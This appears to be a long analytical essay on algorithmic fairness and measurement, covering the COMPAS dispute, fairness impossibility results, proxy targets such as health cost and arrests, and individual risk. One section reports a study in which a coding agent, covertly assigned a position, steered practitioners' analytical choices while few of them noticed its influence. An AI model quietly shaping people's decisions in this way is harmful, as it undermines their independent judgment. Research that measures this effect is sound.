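The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social idea such as fairness. The best-known example is the argument over COMPAS that ProPublica started. Its reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County from 2013 and 2014, looked up who was charged with a new crime within two years, and counted every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows.

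| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated higher risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because this rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, as the precision figures show. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls equal precision "predictive parity" and equal error rates "error rate balance".

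Both sides have a reasonable case. A judge who reads "high risk" needs it to mean the same thing whoever the defendant is. If the court raised the cut-off for one group to even out the errors, it would release some people while jailing others whose estimated risk was lower. But a defendant who would never have reoffended gains nothing from the tool's precision and cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged, which in Broward depended heavily on race.

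Chouldechova showed that no better software could have satisfied everyone. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, FNR the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the precision. The tool correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the whole group. Dividing this by PPV gives everyone it flags, and a fraction 1 − PPV of those flags are wrong. To turn the wrong flags into a false positive rate, divide them by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend:

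$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

In the Broward data, the reoffending rate p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If a tool had a precision of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. A designer can equalise the false positive rates only by letting precision or the false negative rates differ. The conflict disappears only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

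Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the data themselves. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had reoffended. This wrongly included 998 reoffenders and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The 51 and 39 percent come from the same data, so they are probably too high as well. Correcting the error also changes the precision figures, but it hardly changes the false negative rates and does not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds. By 2019 the data had become perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness, and most researchers had used the files as they were. The error was inside the data frame, so they could have found it without studying the courts.

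Selbst and colleagues draw two lessons from the dispute. The more modest one is that mathematics cannot settle which of the conflicting measures to use, so people have to decide by considering the consequences of each error. Wrongly rejecting a résumé denies the applicant a chance at the job, while wrongly accepting one only means an extra interview for the firm. In a bail court, a false positive can keep someone in jail. Chouldechova makes a similar point about a federal risk score meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending. A high score there may lead to help, so a false positive may not be a penalty.

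The more ambitious lesson is that there may be no adequate formula for fairness, for three reasons. The first is that fairness depends partly on procedure. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, while an employer who fires the same person for another reason may not, though the outcome is the same. American employment law also has a rule of thumb that a hiring test is suspect if one group's pass rate is below 80 percent of another's. Some fairness researchers have turned this rule into a mathematical definition of discrimination, but in law a violation only starts the case. The employer can respond that the test is necessary for the job, and the worker can then point to an equally effective test that discriminates less.

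Another reason is context, since whether a distinction is wrongful depends on a society's history and on the setting, such as a school or workplace. The last reason is contestability. Legislatures, courts and campaigners keep changing what counts as discrimination, and Selbst and colleagues think a designer who fixes one meaning in code has taken a side without any public process.

The three reasons differ in strength. A designer can write much of a procedure into software, including the steps of the employment case, though somebody must still decide what a job requires. The designer can also include some context as data. Contestability is harder to accommodate because, even if a definition is right now, it cannot contain people's right to argue about it later.

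The remedy for this trap comes from the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker. They found that a new technology goes through a period of interpretive flexibility, in which different groups want it to solve different problems. The period ends in closure when the relevant groups regard the matter as settled, which may happen because one group is powerful rather than because its design is best. People can also reach closure by redefining the problem to fit the solution they already have. Selbst and colleagues fear that researchers are doing this with fairness by treating a problem as solved once a model satisfies an equation. They recommend keeping the question open for longer and asking whose problem each definition solves.

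### The ripple effect trap

The ripple effect trap is to assume that a social system will stay the same after a tool enters it. Before a court adopts risk scores, a probation officer describes the defendant and the judge forms a view. Afterwards, the judge sees a number first, and may defer to it because it looks rigorous or resent it as a private company's intrusion. The system's goals can shift too. Selbst and colleagues list seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A score that measures only the danger of reoffending may lead judges to give that danger more weight in sentencing, only because it comes with a number.

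Selbst and colleagues point designers to patterns that researchers have seen many times. In one, established groups use new technology to defend or extend their power. When two otherwise identical hospitals bought CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who could run the machines and interpret the images. In another, called reactivity, people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, which gives defendants a reason to lie. If they do, a model fitted to honest answers will make worse predictions. A county might also adopt a tool to release more people, then elect officials who use it to jail more. Selbst and colleagues suggest considering such cases in advance and running a pilot study before full use. Formal models of feedback describe some of these effects precisely.

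### The solutionism trap

Designers fall into the solutionism trap when they never consider that the best answer might not involve technology. Even a careful designer who starts with a model and keeps adding social context will end up with a model. According to Selbst and colleagues, a model will not work when people still disagree about what fairness means or when the system is too complex to model.

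"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" recommends going through the traps in reverse. A team would first ask whether a tool is appropriate at all, then whether its effects are predictable, whether it can adequately represent ideas such as fairness, whether it suits the place where people will use it, and finally whether the model includes the right people. The team could stop at any stage. In the bail example, it would compare a risk score with existing practice and with policies that need no score, such as releasing most people charged with nonviolent crimes.

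Anyone can use this checklist, but the article gives no threshold for "too complex". It also makes the empirical claim, without evidence, that where information is missing, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. Studies in Meehl's tradition are a reason not to assume this, since crude rules with incomplete information usually matched or outperformed experts at forecasting. They don't refute the claim, because better forecasts don't necessarily make a court work better.

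### Which parts of the argument can anyone check?

Some traps involve claims that data could disprove. A court can compare a tool's recommendations with the judge's decisions to see whether a promise about disparity holds, test the tool's accuracy and calibration on local cases, and record what changes after the tool is introduced. The conflict between fairness measures is a theorem. Whether any formula could capture fairness is a conceptual question that no dataset will settle. The choice not to build a tool depends partly on values, although the effects of the alternatives can be studied.

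The traps are also easier to recognise in hindsight. If a tool fails, a critic can always find some part of the context that its designers ignored, because they have to leave out nearly all of it. The list would be more convincing as a predictive guide if someone used it to forecast which projects would fail.

According to the article, "code calcifies", meaning that software freezes a definition that ought to stay open to change. Written law can do this too. *Algorithmic Realism* (Green and Viljoen, 2020) describes American law between about 1860 and the First World War, when judges deduced decisions from general principles and paid little attention to the results. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract, regardless of the conditions that bakers or other workers actually faced. A statute can even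 lock in an algorithm, as when Pennsylvania passed a law in 2010 that called for a risk assessment tool in sentencing.

But the law recovered from *Lochner*. Reformers known as legal realists argued that judges were already making policy and should look at the effects of their decisions. Courts then replaced some strict rules with looser standards. For example, a strict rule might hold that a landowner is never liable for a trespasser's injuries, while a standard lets a court make an exception for a child lured in by something attractive and dangerous. The Dutch welfare system similarly allows officials to depart from the eligibility criteria in compelling personal circumstances, according to *Science and Technology Studies*.

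A programmer can change a line of code faster than a parliament can change a statute, so the text of software is, if anything, less rigid than the text of law. But law usually also has a person who must apply the words to a new case, and a public way to challenge the result. Selbst and colleagues recommend adding something like this to risk scores, through interpretable models and hearings in which a defence lawyer can dispute a score. The claim that "code calcifies" is therefore most convincing for tools whose users cannot make exceptions and whose subjects cannot appeal.

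### How technical researchers have answered

Many researchers in the field accept part of the criticism. Chouldechova, who proved the conflict between fairness measures, writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She also moved the boundary outward by modelling what a court does with a score. In her simplest policy, people rated high risk receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average gap between two groups is then

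$$\Delta = (t_{\max} - t_{\min})\,(FPR_1 - FPR_2)$$

where t is the length of the penalty. If the maximum is a year longer than the minimum, the Broward error rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not. No real court follows such a simple policy, but the formula connects a property of the tool to something that happens to people, which is what Selbst and colleagues had asked for.

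A bolder reply is that designers can turn objections into mathematics. Green and Viljoen quote a team whose plan never went into use because of community resistance, and who answered that the families' concerns "can be modeled as objectives within our general formulation". Green and Viljoen call this formalist incorporation and think it leaves the underlying problem in place. The team is surely right about some concerns. If parents object to long journeys, a planner can add a penalty for long journeys. This approach does less for parents who object that nobody consulted them. But if every formal answer to a criticism counts as more formalism, no technical researcher could ever satisfy the critic.

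Defenders also argue that algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles", in another passage that Green and Viljoen quote. The COMPAS dispute partly supports this argument. ProPublica could count the errors because the county had recorded a score for each defendant, while a judge's unspoken impressions leave no comparable record. Green and Viljoen reply that algorithms clarify only the options included in the model. A risk score can show how many more people would miss court if judges released more defendants, but the model doesn't include the option of abolishing pretrial detention.

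They make a related complaint about Chouldechova, who describes a group's reoffending rate as a constraint that designers cannot control. They concede that this is reasonable on the day a court scores a defendant, but they worry that researchers who always treat the rate as fixed will neglect ways to lower it.

### Algorithmic realism

Green and Viljoen name their proposal, algorithmic realism, after the legal realists. They call the usual outlook in computer science algorithmic formalism. Computer scientists with this outlook, they argue, regard their work as neutral, judge algorithms by internal measures such as speed and accuracy, and assume that algorithms suit every problem. Under algorithmic realism, designers would keep using formal methods but would also state their political commitments, borrow from other disciplines, and ask in each setting whether an algorithm would help.

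One of the two authors had worked as a data scientist for a city ambulance service that wanted faster response times. The obvious project was software to dispatch ambulances more efficiently, but the data showed that many crews were answering calls about people who were homeless, mentally ill or addicted to drugs and who needed social services more than emergency medicine. The service created a unit that travelled by bicycle or car to connect these people with local services, and used the call records to decide when and where the unit would work.

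Green and Viljoen report that the service saw this as a success, but they don't give response times from before and after. The example is still useful because the analyst kept the data but dropped the assumption that the result had to be an algorithm. Green has since expanded the idea into a 2026 book of the same name, which Penguin Random House describes as a step-by-step guide for data scientists.

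### Misabstraction and the Dutch employment service

The suggestion to include one technical and one social element sets a minimum but does not tell designers which parts of the context to choose. de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, offer a method. They define a misabstraction as a description that omits critical context and causes trouble once people use the resulting system. The analyst chooses a frame, names a fact the designers left out, and works out how their description differs from the setting where the system is used, how this limits the system, and what harm or friction could follow.

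De Troya and colleagues tried the method on a tender, the set of documents in which a public body tells possible suppliers what it wants to buy. The tender came from the Dutch employment service UWV, which wanted a system to match jobseekers with vacancies by skill. Six of the tender's 17 documents concerned the system's requirements. To analyse them, the researchers divided the broad sociotechnical frame into three and kept the algorithmic frame.

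| Frame | What the tender left out | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (the model and its data) | Any measure or minimum standard of good matches | Poor matches, perhaps worse for some groups, that no test reveals |
| Operational (caseworkers using the tool) | A way to see why the system suggested a match | Caseworkers cannot give useful feedback or notice bias |
| Organisational (the procedures around it) | A complaints route for jobseekers | Bad recommendations go unreported |
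| Institutional (laws and norms) | Any reference to non-discrimination law | The supplier has no stated duty to look for bias |

Omissions in one frame can cause problems in another. If the tender omits discrimination law, the supplier has less reason to test for bias, the caseworker has no test results to consult, and the jobseeker who never sees a suitable vacancy is harmed.

The tender covered privacy and security at length, included procedures for reporting data breaches, and let caseworkers send feedback to the supplier. UWV therefore went well beyond the minimum of one social element and still missed several that matter, which is good evidence that the minimum is too low to protect anyone. Selbst and colleagues' advice to state which people and decisions a fairness claim covers is more usable, because a buyer can then see what is missing.

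The case is a limited test of the new method. Nobody had built the system yet, so the harms are forecasts. UWV may already have a complaints office, as de Troya and colleagues acknowledge, and the law against discrimination applies whether or not a tender mentions it. They also accept that their method may miss important facts. They suggest using it next on rules for AI, including the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, the class that includes large language models. A more direct test on the Dutch system would be to show the supplier the four omissions before it writes any code, and to check later whether caseworkers and jobseekers ran into the predicted problems.

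## Does the recorded outcome stand for what matters?

The Dutch tender was for a matching system but did not define a good match. UWV could have counted hires, jobs that lasted a year, or jobseekers who thought the work suited them. A model trained on one of these counts might recommend different vacancies from a model trained on another. A model can predict any of these targets accurately on holdout data even if the target is a poor measure of a good match.

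### How a construct becomes a number

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies methods from the social sciences to this problem. Social scientists have long measured constructs, which are things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. The paper asks designers to write down a measurement model, a statistical account of how the construct produces the recorded data, and then to test the model's assumptions.

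Even a person's height needs such a model. If h is the true height and $\epsilon_n$ is the error in the nth measurement, the recorded height is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by larger amounts. A researcher who used these heights to compare the sexes would overestimate the difference. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the errors don't cancel out over many measurements as the random errors of an accurate ruler do.

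Socioeconomic status cannot be measured directly, so researchers infer it from facts such as income, wealth, education and occupation. Even income, the simplest proxy, is easy to measure wrongly. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages a claimant received during a one-month window. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

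Many American school districts measure teachers with a system called EVAAS, which uses changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for how effective a teacher is. Simplified to one subject, its model is

$$\text{score} = \mu + \sum_t w_t\,\tau_t + \epsilon$$

Here μ is the average score in the district or state, the sum covers the pupil's current and earlier teachers, $w_t$ is the share of the teaching that came from teacher t, $\tau_t$ is that teacher's effect on the pupil, and ε is random error. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this model assumes test scores capture everything that makes a teacher effective and, apart from error, depend only on teachers. Suppose the average is 60 and a class with a single teacher averages 66. Even if private tutors account for four of the extra six points, the teacher's estimated effect is six, because the model has no term for tutors.

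### Testing the measurement

Jacobs and Wallach divide the tests of a measurement into reliability (whether it gives consistent results) and construct validity (whether it captures the concept it is meant to measure). They split construct validity into seven kinds. Most of the examples in the table come from *Measurement as Bricolage*, for which Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they chose their target variables.

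| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the result stay the same if the person has not changed? | Universal Credit could record one monthly wage as £1,000 or £2,000, depending on the payday |
| Face validity | Does the measurement look plausible? | A data scientist checked whether diagnosis codes gave the expected rate of a disease |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole construct? | Wrong answers alone don't show that a pupil is abusing hints; response times and hint use matter too |
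| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | Pupils' work in an early online lesson predicted their scores on an established test |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up unrelated things? | Hours spent in an emergency department depend on staffing as well as on illness |
| Predictive validity | Does it go with other outcomes that it should predict? | A "work ethic" score for students tracked who stayed on and graduated |
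| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know? | A measure of offending should fall as people grow older |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people use it? | An essay scorer almost never gave the top mark, so some students rewrote an essay dozens of times |

A target can pass some of these tests and fail others. Spending on a patient's care seems a plausible measure of illness and agrees with other measures of it, since sicker people usually cost more. But it has weak discriminant validity, because spending also reflects how easily a patient can get care.

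### Health cost and health need

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are limited, so many systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance data, excluding race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

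Judged by its own target, cost, the algorithm treated the two groups alike, as Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Their health differed, however. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients with a given number of conditions generated about 1,800 dollars less in costs per year than white patients with the same number, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm ranked them as if they were healthier. In a simulation, sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier white patients above it until no such swap remained. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

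The researchers trained new models on the same data, changing only the target, to find out how much it mattered. When the target was total cost, 14.1 percent of the patients who scored in the top 3 percent were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, 26.7 percent were. The algorithm's manufacturer then reproduced the problem in national data on about 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess of active chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84 percent.

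This comparison is unusually clean evidence because the features and the patients stayed the same while the target changed. Testing how accurately the model predicted cost could not have revealed the problem. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites the case as an example of a model that predicts recorded outcomes accurately but estimates the wrong quantity for its purpose. The new target, a count of conditions, is still a proxy. A condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so the count probably understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

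### Arrest and crime

The hospital had better evidence about health in its own files, but courts have no equivalent record of crime. The documentation for COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years, and whether someone is arrested depends on what the police do as well as what the person does.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two studies that separated people's behaviour from how it was policed. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that police arrested a larger share of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did, because police concentrated on certain areas. Another team used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that some neighbourhoods received more tickets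 than others for the same amount of speeding.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that many risk tools still count an arrest or conviction for any new crime, including drug crimes, and that this may bias their estimates. A court could instead use a tool that counts only violent crimes. Victims often report these, so arrests for them probably depend less on where officers patrol than drug arrests do. But violent crimes are also rarer, which leaves fewer cases to learn from, and a court may care about burglary too.

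Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a feature can make a model worse when its target is a proxy. Designers often assume that extra features can only help, since a model can ignore the useless ones. In an invented example, everyone in two groups has one earlier arrest. Police make an arrest for one offence in two where the first group lives, and for one in four where the second group lives, so one arrest suggests about two past offences in the first group and four in the second. If the average person in both places commits two offences a year, and people tend to move halfway back towards this average, the first group will commit two offences each next year and the second group three. But the first group will have 1 arrest per person and the second only 0.75. A model that uses neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests in the first group, and so ranks the two groups the wrong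 way round for crime. A model that uses only the earlier arrest gives everyone the same score, which is less misleading.

The general result compares two models by their errors about the construct. Let C be offending and Y be arrest. X stands for the features already in the model and Z for the extra one. The smaller model predicts $f_X = E[Y \mid X]$ and the larger one predicts $f_{XZ} = E[Y \mid X, Z]$. Expanding the squares gives

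$$E[(f_{XZ}-C)^2] - E[(f_X-C)^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(f_{XZ}\mid X)] - 2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(f_{XZ}, C\mid X)]$$

The variance term measures how much Z spreads out the predictions for people with the same X, and it is never negative. The covariance term is positive if Z moves those predictions in the same direction as offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the covariance is zero or negative, the larger model cannot have the smaller error. They use this to derive a simple rule for predictions that are linear in Z: the model should exclude Z if, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with arrest and negatively correlated with crime, or the reverse. The equation also implies that Z improves the predictions of crime only if the average covariance is more than half the average variance.

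More features generally help if arrests differ from crimes only by independent random noise, but it is hard for a court to know whether that is true of its data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues fitted models to 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county, with and without a feature for heavily policed areas. The data did not record actual offending, so they had to simulate it. Whether the model should include the feature depended on how strongly they assumed that neighbourhood affects crime, and they could not test that assumption with the arrest records.

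When the target is systematically wrong, analysts need a causal theory just to choose the features. This weakens one of the main practical arguments for prediction, that they can check a model on holdout data without such a theory. It also makes the short feature lists of some court tools easier to defend. The PSA ignores where a defendant lives, which may make its forecasts of arrest worse but could make them better as forecasts of crime.

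### How data scientists choose a target

Data scientists usually have to work with whatever data an organisation has already collected, whereas textbook measurement starts with the construct and then collects data to suit it. Passi and Barocas followed a corporate data science team for 18 months and described one of its projects in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). The client sold car dealers leads on people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and it wanted to improve those leads. The team considered predicting which people a dealer would finance, but the data for this were inadequate. After several changes, it settled on predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500. Passi and Barocas concluded that teams make such choices by negotiating over what the data and the business allow, and rarely with explicit ethical aims in mind.

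Guerdan and colleagues found the same kind of improvisation in their 15 interviews. They call it bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. Their interviewees judged a target by five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, resource requirements, and portability, meaning how easily other institutions could use it. If a target fell short on one of these, they tried to reformulate the problem, and the study identifies five strategies they used to do so.

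In piggybacking, a data scientist borrows a formulation that others have used. One interviewee who worked on university admissions proposed to predict whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because earlier projects had done so. Composing combines several outcomes. The "work ethic" score in the table came from a model that predicted students' grades from their test scores, and grades below the prediction counted as a sign of poor work ethic. Students with low scores were also more willing to copy homework. But low grades may also reflect illness or a night job, so the evidence doesn't show that the score measures work ethic alone.

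Swapping replaces the outcome. An interviewee who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. In bridging, a data scientist predicts an outcome that is easy to collect and checks it against a better one that is available for only a few people, as with the online lesson and the established test. Refining adjusts a definition gradually. One interviewee and a vet revised their definition of an animal disease 20 to 30 times, checking it against clinical notes, and accepted that it might still mislabel a tenth of cases.

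Improvisation can improve validity. The vet's repeated checks against real cases probably improved the disease definition more than a plan drawn up in advance would have. But improvisation can also lead a team to give up. Another interviewee had built an accurate model for detecting coeliac disease, then realised that only patients who already looked ill to their doctors had test results. The team found no way around this and abandoned the project.

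### Does a predictable target make a better one?

The interviewees were much stricter about predictive performance than about validity. Several had fixed cut-offs for performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. They would accept a flaw in validity if the stakes seemed low or the alternative was expensive. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance is easy to reduce to one number, while judging validity requires many kinds of evidence.

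One can sensibly argue for a minimum level of predictability, because random error makes a target harder to predict. If two records differ only in how noisy they are, the more predictable one is the better measure of the construct. A target that nobody can predict is also useless for ranking people.

Systematic error makes a target easier to predict. If patients with poor access to care spend less every year, their past spending helps predict their future spending, even though both understate their need for care. The same applies to arrests in a neighbourhood that police patrol heavily year after year. A team that tries several targets and keeps the one with the highest AUC may therefore be favouring targets that reflect stable institutional habits.

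The diabetes project shows another way a model can score well. Its features included kidney function tests closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so the model may have performed well only by recovering that definition. The interviewee accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter in a clinic. An AUC cut-off is safer if a team applies it only to targets that have already passed some validity tests. Fifteen interviews with people from the researchers' own professional networks cannot show how often predictability leads teams to worse targets.

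### When an AI agent suggests the outcome

Data scientists now make many of these choices together with language models. In a randomised trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), participants evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to choose an outcome measure (crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost), a comparison method, which farms to include and how to weight them, and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

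Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin flip that participants didn't know about decided which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for its side, and participants went along with it 86 percent of the time across the four analytical choices, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report 92 percent for the outcome measure alone. When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

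The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 percentage points) that was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the positions assigned to the agent predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The choice of outcome and methods may therefore have determined much of the participants' conclusion.

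Deferring was not necessarily a mistake, since both options were reasonable. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, also lists several limits. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, used only one task with synthetic data, and registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and a hospital analyst who knows the patients might resist more. On the other hand, in 77 percent of the decisions the agent stated its position before the participant took one, which could easily happen in ordinary work too.

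KIberblick also reports that an agent with no assigned position chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If analysts in many institutions accept such defaults, they may all adopt the same proxy, including its flaws, and each may believe the choice was their own.

### Is there a correct target?

Finding a better proxy is partly a technical problem, but it becomes political if people disagree about the idea it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed idea from disputes about what the idea means. They think recent arguments over definitions of fairness are about what fairness means, and therefore about values.

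One can distinguish a lack of data from a disagreement about what to measure by asking whether the parties would still disagree if they could record anything they liked. A judge and a defence lawyer who both want to predict future violence would prefer a complete record of violent acts to a record of arrests. They agree on what to measure but lack the data. If the lawyer thinks that drug possession should not count as a danger to the public and the judge thinks it should, a perfect record of every crime would not settle their disagreement. Schools face a similar disagreement if some parents want teachers to raise test scores and others care more about curiosity.

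Many cases, including the hospital algorithm, have both problems. If a programme exists to help the sickest patients, chronic conditions are a better target than cost. But Jacobs and Wallach describe the purpose of such programmes as finding the patients who will benefit most, and a very sick patient may gain less from extra appointments than a moderately sick one. An insurer that mainly wants to save money has reason to predict cost, but would also need to know which costs the programme can reduce. The relabelling test shows that cost is a poor proxy for illness, but not which of these purposes the programme should serve.

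When a construct is disputed, a designer who searches for the one valid target falls into something like the formalism trap. The institution could instead state which purpose it chose, show who would gain or lose a place under the alternatives, and give the people affected a say in the choice. It can still test afterward whether its measure is valid. For example, a measure of curiosity that depends mostly on how talkative a child is would be bad even for parents who agree that curiosity matters most.

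### The proxies that people use

Defenders of prediction can reply that doctors, judges and teachers don't observe constructs either. A doctor choosing patients for a care programme may rely on how often they visit or how well they describe their symptoms, and both may depend on access to care, as cost does. Such proxies, like the unspoken impressions of judges in the COMPAS dispute, leave no record to test.

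The trial with the coding agent somewhat supports this reply, since most participants' explanations left out an influence that the researchers knew was strong. Asking experts how they reached a decision may therefore reveal little about the proxies they used. With the hospital algorithm, by contrast, researchers could read the target, measure the error and train a new model. A hospital that relied on hundreds of doctors would have had to find the same bias in each of them and retrain them, which is harder than retraining a model.

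One danger of a written proxy is that a single mistake in it affects everyone. Doctors who use different rough signs will make different mistakes, so one may notice a patient whom another overlooks. A doctor can also see that a patient with low bills is very ill, and act on that without waiting for a new prediction target.

The problem also affects the evidence that statistical rules outperform experts. Researchers in Meehl's tradition scored both against recorded outcomes, such as grades or new offences on file. If the record is a poor proxy, an expert who correctly judges what it stands for will sometimes count as wrong, while a rule fitted to the record gets credit for reproducing its errors. The New York bail study is less affected, because the law limited judges to considering missed hearings, which courts record directly. A comparison of doctors with a model trained on cost would be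 much less informative unless somebody also examined a sample of the patients.

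## Can the relevant facts be fixed in advance?

A doctor who examines a patient may learn something that the insurance data doesn't contain, and a judge who meets a defendant may learn something that isn't in the file. Two defendants with the same nine facts on file get the same PSA scores, even if one has just started a steady job and the other has just lost a home. Any rule that works from a fixed record treats people with identical records alike. This makes the rule consistent, but its designers have to list the relevant facts before they know whom it will be applied to.

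### The professor's broken leg

Meehl's example of a professor with a broken leg shows why the relevant facts are hard to fix in advance. The professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but a prediction based on that rate does not account for his injury. Designers could add a feature for broken legs, but it would not cover a funeral, a blizzard or a sick child. Each of these events is rare, so past cases offer little evidence of its effect, and nobody can list all such events beforehand.

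According to Recht, Meehl's answer was to count how often an expert's exceptions prove correct. Suppose a table gives each of 50 parolees a 90 percent chance of not reoffending, but an officer predicts that each of them will. If 30 reoffend, the officer was right more often than the table, even if the reason was different in each case. If only ten do, the officer was usually wrong, and the board should keep to the table when it needs a yes or no. Even then, the parolees the officer picked out reoffended at twice the predicted rate, so the officer had probably noticed something that the table lacked.

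This check is slow, because an officer who makes two exceptions a year needs 25 years to reach 50. A board could pool the exceptions of many officers, but that would hide the officers who make good ones. Among the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, only one in ten did better than the algorithm when overriding it.

### One person, several risks

Allport's view that each delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not raises a deeper problem than missing features, namely what "the risk" of one person could mean. Dawid (2014) examines this question in *On Individual Risk* and finds no definition that fully works.

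Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Karl has failed 10 percent of his other exams, and 40 percent of the other students have failed this one. Somebody who knew only the first figure could reasonably put his risk of failing at 10 percent, and somebody who knew only the second could reasonably put it at 40 percent. A better forecast would combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam, though Dawid notes that it is far from obvious how to do this. Doctors face the same problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that valid risk models often give the same patient very different risks, because they use different risk factors and so compare the patient with different groups.

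Dawid uses "deep" risk to mean the value that a risk estimate would settle on as more facts were added, and sees little evidence that such a value exists. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, we could use the death rate among people who match him on the known facts. Each extra fact leaves fewer matches, until only Sam remains and there is no rate to use. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, even a coin toss might become predictable, and its deep probability would be 0 or 1. Allport may be right about this limit, but no parole board has such detailed information.

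Dawid also tries the opposite approach, which starts with forecasts for individuals and tests them against what happens. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on even days. A forecaster who always gives a 50 percent chance of rain matches the overall frequency of rain, but not the frequency on odd days. To pass a strict test, forecasts must match frequencies in every subset of days that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Dawid shows that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass, their forecasts must eventually agree. They agree only in the long run, so this result doesn't fix the risk of any one person, and no forecasting method is guaranteed to pass the test.

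Risk in this sense always belongs to a person together with a record. If H is a short file and K is a longer one that includes everything in H, then

$$P(Y=1\mid H) = E\big[P(Y=1\mid K)\,\big|\,H\big]$$

The risk based on the short file is the average of the risks based on the longer one. Suppose 100 prisoners each have a 40 percent risk of violence based on the short file. Based on the longer file, 50 of them might have a 10 percent risk and the other 50 a 70 percent risk. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, yet the risk for a prisoner in the second group is 40 percent based on the short file and 70 percent based on the longer one.

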